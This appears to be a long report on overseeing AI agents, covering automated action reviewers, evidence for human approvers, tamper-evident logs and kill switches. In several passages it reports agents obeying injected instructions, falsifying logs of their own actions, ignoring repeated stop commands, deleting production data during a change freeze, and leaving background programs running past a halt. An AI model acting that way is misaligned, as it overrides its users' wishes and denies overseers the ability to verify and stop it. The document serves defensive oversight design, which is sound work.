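Anthropic looked at ordinary use, but only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as graded by a model, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users or their work.

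### How OpenAI's reviewer compares

OpenAI's Auto-review checks an action only when Codex asks to go beyond the limits of its sandbox or use a tool that requires approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
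- 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
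| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Manual approval returns, or an unattended run ends | The software interrupts the agent's current turn |
| Missed cases of an agent going too far | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates in the last row aren't comparable. Claude Code's reviewer missed only 5.7% of the synthetic cases Anthropic tested it on, so real cases may be harder to catch. OpenAI's reviewer might also do worse on real cases.

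The two companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. Codex's reviewer can see where a job's name came from and sometimes looks up missing facts, but it also reads the agent's account of what it is doing. The coding tool Cursor gives its reviewer even more freedom to investigate. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, because the command alone doesn't show what the script does.

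Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both Claude Code and Codex by planting hostile instructions in material that the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with auto mode on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these automated reviewers, the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%, so most of the gap came from the underlying models. Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Codex. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

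In Codex, a user can approve an action the reviewer refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one more attempt. The reviewer checks the action again, taking the approval into account, and can still refuse it if the company's policy doesn't let users make that exception.

OpenAI cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands, and it does not review actions that stay within the sandbox, even harmful ones. In the example above, 93% of actions went unreviewed for that reason. An automated reviewer therefore depends on a well-drawn capability envelope.

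### Who checks the reviewer?

If an automated reviewer checks an agent's actions, somebody still has to check the reviewer's decisions, and if another model does that, somebody has to check that model too. If the agent misunderstands what a command does, a reviewer built on the same model may also misunderstand it in the same way. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a Claude model reviews other Claude models. At OpenAI, the code reviewer and the code generator were part of the same Codex model (Trębacz, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*).

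Suppose two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a dangerous action about 3% of the time (0.17 × 0.17). If they have identical blind spots, both miss it 17% of the time and the second reviewer adds nothing. An operator can find out which case is closer to the truth only by counting the dangerous actions that both reviewers miss, because their separate miss rates are the same in either case.

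Using a model from another developer should make shared mistakes less likely, though models trained on similar data may still have some in common. Wang and colleagues' study gives some support for independent review. In hindsight, they judged that independent models reading the evidence the agents had ignored were among the controls that could have reached most of the failures. But they didn't test whether the models would have noticed the problems.

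Operators can also check a random sample of the actions that the reviewer allowed, because records of blocked actions can't show what the reviewer missed. OpenAI does this in its safety monitoring by further reviewing a random 5% of the activity that passes an initial screening, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

However, sampling finds mistakes slowly, and only after the harm is done. If the retailer's reviewer lets through one dangerous action an hour, a 5% sample will include one of them about every 20 hours. The sample would also contain about 3,000 actions an hour, far too many for three people to check. A slower, more thorough model would have to examine most of them, and staff would check a small share of its decisions.

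An operator can find some of a reviewer's weaknesses before giving it any authority. Anthropic's Claude Approvals tool approves code changes according to a team's written policy. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start the tool in a mode that only observes. Staff keep making the decisions and can compare them with the tool's.

Gomes and McPeak also tested Cursor's reviewer by giving it the same case several times. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four, its instructions were usually too vague. An operator could send such cases to a person until someone clarifies the policy.

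These checks make a reviewer's mistakes rarer and easier to find, but a person is still needed where one mistake would be unacceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for several layers of protection so that a failure in one doesn't decide the outcome. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. Its engineers acknowledge that replacing careful human approval with auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

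For these actions, the rule that requires human review shouldn't depend on a model's estimate of the risk. On the Claude Code team, a change can skip human review if a classifier wrongly rates it as low-risk, but some kinds of change always need a person. People miss things too, so the list of actions that always need review has to be short enough for them to read each request properly.

An agent's change to instructions that other agents follow should wait for a person, however harmless it looks. At the retailer, an edit to the shared policy file costs nothing and anyone can undo it in seconds, so most scoring systems would allow it. But the mistaken note in the earlier example led to hundreds of wrong refunds in ten minutes, and restoring the file wouldn't bring the money back. Cost and reversibility alone are therefore not enough to decide which actions should wait.

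## What should a person see before deciding?

A person deciding on an agent's action should see the original instruction, exactly what the agent is about to do, what will change and whether that can be undone. As much of this as possible should come from records that the agent didn't write. In one experiment, people who saw only a short description of each request approved 55% of the unsafe ones, while people with fuller, better organised evidence approved 24%. But a clearer display can make people more confident in a wrong answer, especially if it repeats the agent's account of its work.

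### The fields of an evidence bundle

Some requests look harmless until the reviewer knows what led to them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer can tell that the request violates the user's instruction only by comparing that instruction with what went into the file.

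An evidence bundle puts those facts in one place. It has ten fields:

- the original goal, in the exact words of the person who set it
- the exact action, including the tool, amount and recipient, copied from the software that will carry it out
- the chain of delegation, from the person whose authority the agent is using to the agent making the request
- what will change, ideally as a comparison of before and after
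- whether anyone can undo the action, and how
- the records the agent relied on, with links and the name of whoever created each one
- the assumptions the agent made where it had no information
- the checks that passed, failed or never ran
- the alternatives, including any that another agent preferred
- what will happen, and when, if the person does nothing

Several existing proposals cover parts of this list. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, gives human reviewers the state before and after each disputed action, the difference between the two, and the reason the automated judges disagreed. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted to know whether an action matched their intent, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) treats a minimum bundle as a test of the whole system. If an operator can't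 produce one for a risky action, outsiders will struggle to verify its claim to be in control.

### A disputed refund batch

The retailer's escalation inbox grouped five $340 refunds for the same coffee machine. Suppose all five customers report a leak, and the case agents propose full refunds. Another agent, which handles spare parts, objects because the supplier says a new seal stops the leak. The support manager opens this bundle:

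| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | "Refund faulty items in full within 60 days of purchase" | Support manager's instruction |
| Exact action | Pay $340 to the original card on each of five orders, $1,700 in all | Payment tool |
| Delegation | Support manager, then orchestrator, then five case agents | Login system |
| What will change | $1,700 leaves the company and five complaints close | Payment tool |
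| Can it be undone? | No, unless customers agree to pay the money back | Payment tool |
| Records relied on | Five customer messages, three with photos; one supplier notice | Message system, shared files |
| Assumptions | All five machines leak for the same reason | Case agents |
| Checks | Passed: card, amount and purchase date. Failed: one customer already has a replacement. Not run: whether a new seal works | Payment tool, order database |
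| Alternatives | Send each customer a $12 seal | Parts agent, which opposes the refunds |
| If nobody decides | Refunds stay on hold; customers hear about the delay at 11:00 | Escalation inbox |

A prompt that read "Approve five refunds, $1,700?" would leave out the replacement and the objection. With the bundle, the manager can refuse the refund on the order that already has a replacement. She can then decide whether a machine that needs a $12 seal counts as faulty under her own instruction, which nobody could determine from a log. The inbox has to let her answer for each order separately, or she would have to delay four customers' refunds to stop one payment.

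The agents supply only the assumptions and the alternatives, because no other system records them. Everything else comes from the manager or the company's own software.

### How much the evidence helps

Hossain and colleagues tested how people decide with different amounts of evidence. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four displays and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
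|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The consequence display put one statement just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement linked to the supporting log entries, and the reviewer had to judge whether sending the attachment would break the rule.

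Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising them may have helped further, but the estimate adjusted for differences between people and scenarios ranged from a 20-point drop in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the log or the organised consequence display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

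Better evidence also takes longer to read. A reviewer who needs 33 seconds per request instead of 16 gets through about half as many, which is another reason to send people fewer requests. Half the requests these volunteers reviewed were unsafe. Someone who sees almost only harmless requests would probably read them less carefully.

### What people miss in step-by-step displays

Many agents show their work as a long list of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its actions beside screenshots.

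In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the step lists repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

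The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants, most of whom had taken part before, judged whether finished answers were correct. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still fail at one step, such as reading the wrong price, and a flowchart tends to hide that. But each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap between displays may reflect how hard the tasks were. The checklist also took the longest to use, and some participants felt lost without the steps.

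For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist and assumptions to the full list of steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They judged 77% correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

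With 12 people, the time saving could also be chance. The rise in confidence only just passes the usual statistical test, but it has a plausible explanation. The researchers built the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks made people more confident.

Even an accurate tick can mislead someone who doesn't know what the check covered. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

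The reviewers did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's balance. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. A bundle for that program should say that all checks passed and that none of them included a refund.

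### The agent's account and the system's record

In the pizza task, one participant also ordered two side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it. Only checking the cart could show that it held just two items.

An agent's summary may differ from what the agent did, but it can still show a reviewer where to look. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that an explanation point to evidence people can inspect separately, such as test results and records of changes. The paper also warns against letting an agent control the evidence about its own actions. If an agent writes both a piece of code and the only test of it, passing that test is weak evidence that the code works.

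Checking the result may not be enough either. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a laboratory that asked an agent to average the movement of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, the result fell within the accepted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

Many models also produce visible reasoning, the text they generate while working through a problem. It comes closer to the decision than a summary written afterwards, but it can't show that an action is safe, because a model can write down one strategy and follow another. It can still give a reviewer grounds for suspicion. Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best available tools for spotting trouble, partly because models can't solve some tasks without writing certain steps down. They advise against using safety monitors'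 scores to train agents, since that could reward agents for hiding their reasoning.

The system's own record comes from software outside the agent, such as a payment tool or a mail server. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's log records that a user confirmed this in the chat window. The mail server records the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that email. If that server's log is complete, the company's claim is false, even though the agent's log records a confirmation.

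System records have limits too. The payment tool can show that $340 left the company, but not whether the coffee machine leaked. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses signed approval records to guard against someone later denying or changing an approval, but a signature can't show that the approver read the request.

### Logs that agents can't rewrite

A record of an agent's actions is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). In July 2026, agents falsified the record of their own actions by making one command look like another, Defense One reported in *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*.

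An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Many such logs also reveal tampering by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code calculated from an entry's contents. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. A forger could recalculate every later hash, so the operator regularly sends the newest one to an outside party. The hashes in a rewritten log wouldn't match the outside copy. Entries added since the last hash was sent are still unprotected, because someone could delete them from the end of the log without causing a mismatch.

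An unaltered log can still be incomplete, since an action that nobody recorded leaves no broken link. *Hearsay* (2026) addresses this by comparing two records of the same run. A separate process, which the agent's software can't control, records every request to the model and every reply in a ledger. If something in the ledger is missing from the agent's log, it was omitted. Entries that appear only in the agent's log were invented or rewritten, apart from a short list of legitimate exceptions. However, examiners mostly cite the agent's own words from the ledger, and an entry can show that the agent wrote them but not that they are true.

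The retailer could compare its agents' case notes with the payment tool's log in the same way. Any payment or note without a match in the other record would need explaining.

### When many agents contributed to a decision

In a collective, each agent has its own instructions, messages and memory, so no single log contains the whole decision. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

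Shared files can also make a mistake look like evidence. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in 2025. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A reviewer who saw only the file's name under "records relied on" might also have believed the list existed. A label showing the file's creator and source would have revealed the problem.

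Reid and colleagues recommend a structured note whenever one agent hands work to another. It records the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context. For one of the leaking coffee machines, it might read:

- Objective: resolve a customer's complaint about a leak
- From: orchestrator
- To: case agent 212
- Task: decide whether the order qualifies for a refund
- Context: the customer's message, one photo and the supplier's notice

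A reviewer can follow the job by reading the notes instead of every message. Ordinary software should fill in each note's sender and receiver, because an agent could get them wrong. The notes also need to preserve disagreement. Otherwise, an objection from the parts agent could disappear when the orchestrator summarises the case. The decision record in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* keeps dissenting views alongside the final recommendation.

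*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping these records consistent to whoever operates the orchestration software, including when agents from several organisations take part. It also recommends logging the plans that agents considered and rejected, which would help fill in the alternatives field.

A message map shows agents as points and the messages between them as lines. People who run several agents often watch a row of separate text windows instead. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, complains in *The Control Room for Agentic AI* that such windows don't show what the agents are doing or how they relate to one another. A map that includes shared files could show that all five case agents relied on the same supplier notice. Their agreement about the cause of the leak would then count as one piece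 of evidence instead of five. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly treats agreement between two agents built on the same model as one opinion.

With thousands of cases, even a map becomes crowded. Reid and colleagues suggest tools that search all the agents' logs together and group similar events. If staff found a mistake in the supplier's notice, they could search for every refund that relied on it. Grouping could show them that hundreds of alerts came from one cause, even if they didn't yet know what to search for.

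Models can also search logs for decisions a person should check, but they miss many. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions. The models had to find the decision that needed the user's attention, without seeing the user's later feedback. The best score was about 0.52 out of 1. Grouping the evidence by activity, with links to its source, helped in most of the tests. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume a decision is fine because the tool didn't flag it.

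Reid and colleagues propose a reconstruction test to find out whether this material is usable. The operator regularly takes a sample of finished jobs and asks reviewers to work out what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The operator then measures how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, which handovers they missed and how confident they felt.

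The retailer could test its review process by giving the coffee-machine case to a staff member who hasn't seen it. She should be able to find that one customer already had a replacement and that five agents had relied on one notice. If that takes her 40 minutes, nobody could have done it properly in the two minutes the inbox allows. Her confidence also matters, because a reviewer who is wrong but sure has no reason to open the logs. Someone has to establish the right answer beforehand, so the retailer could test only a small sample of cases this way.

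### Do summaries inform people or persuade them?

People can't supervise a large group of agents without summaries, but a summary can lead them to approve a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers generally build agents to choose how they present their own work. A reviewer who reads only that presentation is judging how convincing the agent's case is.

The display experiments had different results. In the Microsoft study, the checklist made people more confident in wrong answers. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organised evidence than with the full log, though the difference was uncertain. The source of the summary may explain the contrast. The Microsoft checklist showed the agent's own claims as ticks, whereas Hossain and colleagues used statements based on a recorder outside the agent and left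 the verdict to the reviewer. But the tasks also differed, and neither study compared the two kinds of summary directly.

The statements in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were also correct. When they tested the monitoring software separately on 120 violations, it missed seven and couldn't reach a verdict on another six. A missed violation could lead to a summary that is wrong but shows no sign of doubt. Hossain and colleagues want researchers to test whether people notice such errors, and they recommend showing where evidence is missing.

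Operators should have separate software write the summary from system records and put failed checks and missing evidence above any recommendation. For the most serious decisions, the reviewer could record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. That takes longer, but it reduces the recommendation's influence on the reviewer.

An operator can also measure how much summaries sway reviewers by planting errors in some of them while leaving the underlying records correct. One group of reviewers gets the summaries and the records, and another gets only the records. If the group with summaries approves more of the bad actions, the summaries are persuading reviewers rather than informing them.

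## What must a kill switch stop, and how fast?

A kill switch has to stop the agents and also the payments they have requested, the jobs they have scheduled and the sub-agents they have started, all of which can carry on after the agents halt. It also has to work quickly, because 1,000 agents that each act once a second take 1.8 million actions in half an hour. People can't notice a problem, understand it and respond at that pace, so operators need a mild automatic pause that gives a person time to decide on anything more drastic. Even a fast stop does not undo actions the agents have already taken, such as deleting a database.

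### Seven ways to stop an agent

The name suggests a single button, but an operator can halt agents in at least seven ways:

| Method | What it halts | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new work | New cases and new sub-agents | Every case already open |
| Pause | Each agent's next step | Commands already running and requests already sent |
| Make read-only | Payments, edits and deletions | Reading, and any messages the operator still allows |
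| Revoke credentials | Requests to any system that checks the agent's login | Sessions that a system opened earlier and doesn't recheck |
| End the processes | The programs that run the agents | Jobs handed to other systems, and software that restarts the agents |
| Cut network access | Traffic between the agents and everything beyond the cut | Work on the agents' own machines, and jobs on the far side of the cut |
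| Cut access to the model | The agents' planning | Programs the agents have already started |

The list runs roughly from mild to drastic, but a drastic method can miss something that a milder one would have stopped. In the job-queue experiment, for example, agents set up background programs that didn't need a model once they were running. Those programs would have kept polling after an operator cut access to the model, but revoking their logins would have blocked their requests.

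The right method depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose again that a mistaken note in the retailer's policy file leads agents to refund every complaint. If the retailer only refuses new work, the 1,000 open cases will still finish, and about 670 of them will end in a wrong refund. Pausing every agent prevents that, but it also delays customers who only want to know where their parcel is. Making the agents read-only stops the refunds and lets the agents keep answering those customers. But it wouldn't stop an agent that is leaking customer records, since the agent only needs to read the records and send them.

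Operators also have to choose how widely to apply a stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. A narrow stop requires each agent to have its own identity. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business announced a service in December 2026 that gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests that companies list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can limit or revoke.

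Cutting access to the model is the bluntest way to stop agents. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not separate those users from Americans.

A harness can also switch to a second company's model when it loses the first, as Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. He argues that the harness itself has to stop, and that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee this, because a harness is small and can run anywhere. His argument applies to an agent loose on unknown machines, but the retailer knows where its harnesses run and can end them.

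### Payments, queues and orphaned agents

Suppose the support manager halts all 1,000 agents at 10:10. Refunds that an agent had decided on but not yet requested won't happen. A refund waiting in the payment tool's queue will still go out unless the halt reaches that tool as well. If the bank has accepted a refund but not completed it, the retailer may be able to recall it. Once the refund is complete, the retailer can only ask the customer to return the money. Gulf News makes the same point about a hypothetical payment agent, and warns that operators can see a quiet dashboard and think a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

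*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real attack in which someone reached a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept mistakenly dispatching field technicians while staff tried to stop it, and halting the bot didn't recall the technicians who had already set out.

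Sub-agents are harder to find than payments. A stop order passed down the chain, from the orchestrator to its case agents and from each case agent to its helpers, can miss some sub-agents. If the orchestrator has crashed, it can't pass the order on, and the case agents below it become orphans. Even when every agent is working properly, there is a race, because an agent that hasn't yet received the order can start a new helper that isn't on any list.

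The retailer could deal with both problems by stopping its agents in this order:

1. Block the launch of new agents everywhere.
2. Revoke the orchestrator's authority, along with everything that other agents derived from it.
3. Halt every agent on a list that separate software keeps, so that the list survives the orchestrator.
4. Count the agents still running, and repeat until there are none.

Delegated permissions can remain active after the original grant ends. For the second step to work, the payment tool has to check that the original grant is still valid before each payment.

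A more robust method is to give agents permissions that expire unless renewed, which engineers call leases. At the retailer, each agent's access might last 60 seconds, and a separate service would renew it only if the agent's orchestrator is running and nobody has ordered a stop. To halt the agents, the service stops renewing their access. An orphan, an agent on a broken connection and a forgotten helper would all lose access within a minute, without receiving any message. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends a similar measure, credentials that expire after a set time.

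Leases make agents depend on the renewal service, which handles about 17 renewals a second for 1,000 agents. If the service fails for more than a minute, every agent stops, including those doing urgent work. Shorter leases stop agents sooner but make brief faults more likely to disrupt the business. A lease also cannot stop a refund that the bank has already accepted.

Finally, a kill switch must keep other software from restarting the agents. Many companies run programs that restart any service that stops unexpectedly, and such a program may mistake a halted agent for a crashed one. A job scheduled for midnight can also restart the agents. The halt therefore has to leave a record that all of this software checks before launching anything, and only an authorised person should be able to clear that record.

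### The inbox that kept emptying

Wang and colleagues report that in 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, started bulk-deleting the Gmail inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

Her commands went to the agent as messages, whereas ending the process didn't require the agent to do anything. A kill switch must not depend on the agent's cooperation, because an agent can miss, misread or ignore an order to stop.

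Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents from two public databases. In 42 of them, someone recognised a problem and tried to stop the system, override it or hand over to a person, but failed to regain control. Users who succeeded generally did so from outside the system, with a second device or an administrator's help. The researchers conclude that users can delegate authority to an agent but have almost no way to limit it, and that the limits that did exist usually meant switching off a whole feature. Prohibitions typed into a prompt also failed. For example, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes.

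The conclusion is an interpretation of the incidents, since nobody counted the controls that each product offered. The databases also draw on news reports, which rarely cover cases where a stop button worked. And the researchers define agents broadly enough to include a German man's smart speaker, which played music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was away. He couldn't turn it off from his phone, and neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. Still, the inbox case clearly shows the gap the researchers describe. A pause button on the phone, connected to the harness instead of the model, would have saved most of the emails.

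### The arithmetic of stop latency

Stop latency is detection time plus decision time plus propagation time. The number of actions that agents take during it is

actions = number of agents × actions per second × stop latency in seconds

If 1,000 agents each act once a second, they take 1,000 × 1 × 1,800 = 1.8 million actions during a stop latency of 30 minutes. A budget of one action a minute per agent lowers the total to 30,000. The cap reduces the damage by a factor of 60 whether or not anyone is watching, but it slows useful work by up to the same factor.

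Thirty minutes isn't an extreme figure. Under OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts, responders have thirty minutes after receiving an alert to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Detection and propagation take additional time.

The next table uses invented but plausible times to compare three ways of stopping the same 1,000 agents.

| Who notices and who stops | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Actions at one a second | Actions at one a minute |
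|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person notices, decides and halts the agents by hand | 15 min | 10 min | 5 min | 1,800,000 | 30,000 |
| Software raises an alarm and a person presses a switch | 10 s | 5 min | 10 s | 320,000 | 5,333 |
| Software raises an alarm and pauses the agents | 10 s | 0 | 10 s | 20,000 | 333 |

In the middle row, the person's decision takes up 94% of the time, so a switch that spread the halt in one second instead of ten would prevent only 3% of the actions. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes a related objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He thinks it is harder to know in time which agent to stop than to stop it.

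Detection may also take longer than the ten seconds allowed here. Anthropic tested the monitoring it used with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time, which leaves about 12 that they caught in some runs but not others. When the monitors miss an attack, detection takes as long as a person needs to notice it.

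Some actions are too fast for any of these arrangements. A coding agent working on a routine task for the company PocketOS deleted its production database and every backup stored with it in about nine seconds. Even the fastest row in the table allows ten seconds for detection alone. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was taking the lead. The PocketOS agent used a credential that was issued for managing domain names but also allowed deletion. An operator can prevent damage this fast only in advance, for example by issuing a credential that can't delete anything.

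### Which stops should be automatic?

An automatic stop saves the time a person would take to decide, but it also halts agents that were doing nothing wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm per minute while agents keep running, *T* the minutes a person needs to decide, and *F* the cost of one false stop. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if

p × H × T > (1 − p) × F

The mistaken note costs the retailer about $2,667 a minute in wrong refunds. If the staff need three minutes to decide, waiting for them costs $8,000 when the alarm is real. If one alarm in ten is real, an automatic stop saves $800 per alarm on average.

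An automatic pause on refunds, which staff release after three minutes if the alarm is false, delays about 100 legitimate refunds. If that costs $100 in complaints and staff time, the expected cost is $90. The pause is clearly worth that, and would be even if only about one alarm in 80 were real. By contrast, cutting all 1,000 agents off from their model for an afternoon might cost $20,000, for an expected cost of $18,000, so a person should make that decision.

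The two also work well together. The automatic pause stops the refunds, which were costing $2,667 a minute, so the staff can take 20 minutes to decide whether to do something more drastic.

The best automatic triggers are quantities that ordinary software can count, such as spending per minute, the number of running agents or a sudden rise in blocked actions. Some products use a model's judgement or a score instead. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a Trust3 AI product that can halt an agent when its security score falls below a set level. OpenAI gave less detail about its method in Axios, but its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

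Automatic stops also have weaknesses. An attacker who learns what triggers them can use them to shut the business down. If 79 alarms in 80 are false, staff may start lifting the pause without checking, just as they approve prompts without reading them. Pausing an agent while it is moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither. The software should let such a step finish, or reverse it, before pausing the agent.

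### The precedent in securities trading

Securities firms ran fast automated systems long before anyone ran AI agents, and regulators have written rules for stopping those systems. *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide to shutting down models, opens with the best-known failure of such a system. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital updated its trading software and lost a fortune within 45 minutes.

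The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the details in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still had a function that Knight no longer used, and the new orders activated it. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

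All three parts of stop latency appear in the order. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to repair the system while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well. A plain halt wouldn't have required anyone to find the cause first.

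The US market-access rule, which the Commission adopted in 2010, was already in force. It requires brokers to have controls that stop orders from reaching an exchange if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but hadn't linked that account to automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Limits on AI agents also need software to enforce them.

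Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. The US stock market halts trading for everyone automatically, so no one has to judge whether a fall in prices makes sense. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading pauses for 15 minutes. It pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020.

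The market-wide halt resembles the retailer's automatic pause on refunds, since both use a simple measurement to trigger a short stop that gives people time to think. But trading is easier to halt. Orders have a standard format and go through a limited number of venues, which can refuse them, and an unexecuted order can usually still be cancelled. An agent's actions go to many unrelated services, and a sent email can't be cancelled. A market-wide halt also stops competitors, whereas a retailer that pauses its agents does so while its competitors keep operating.

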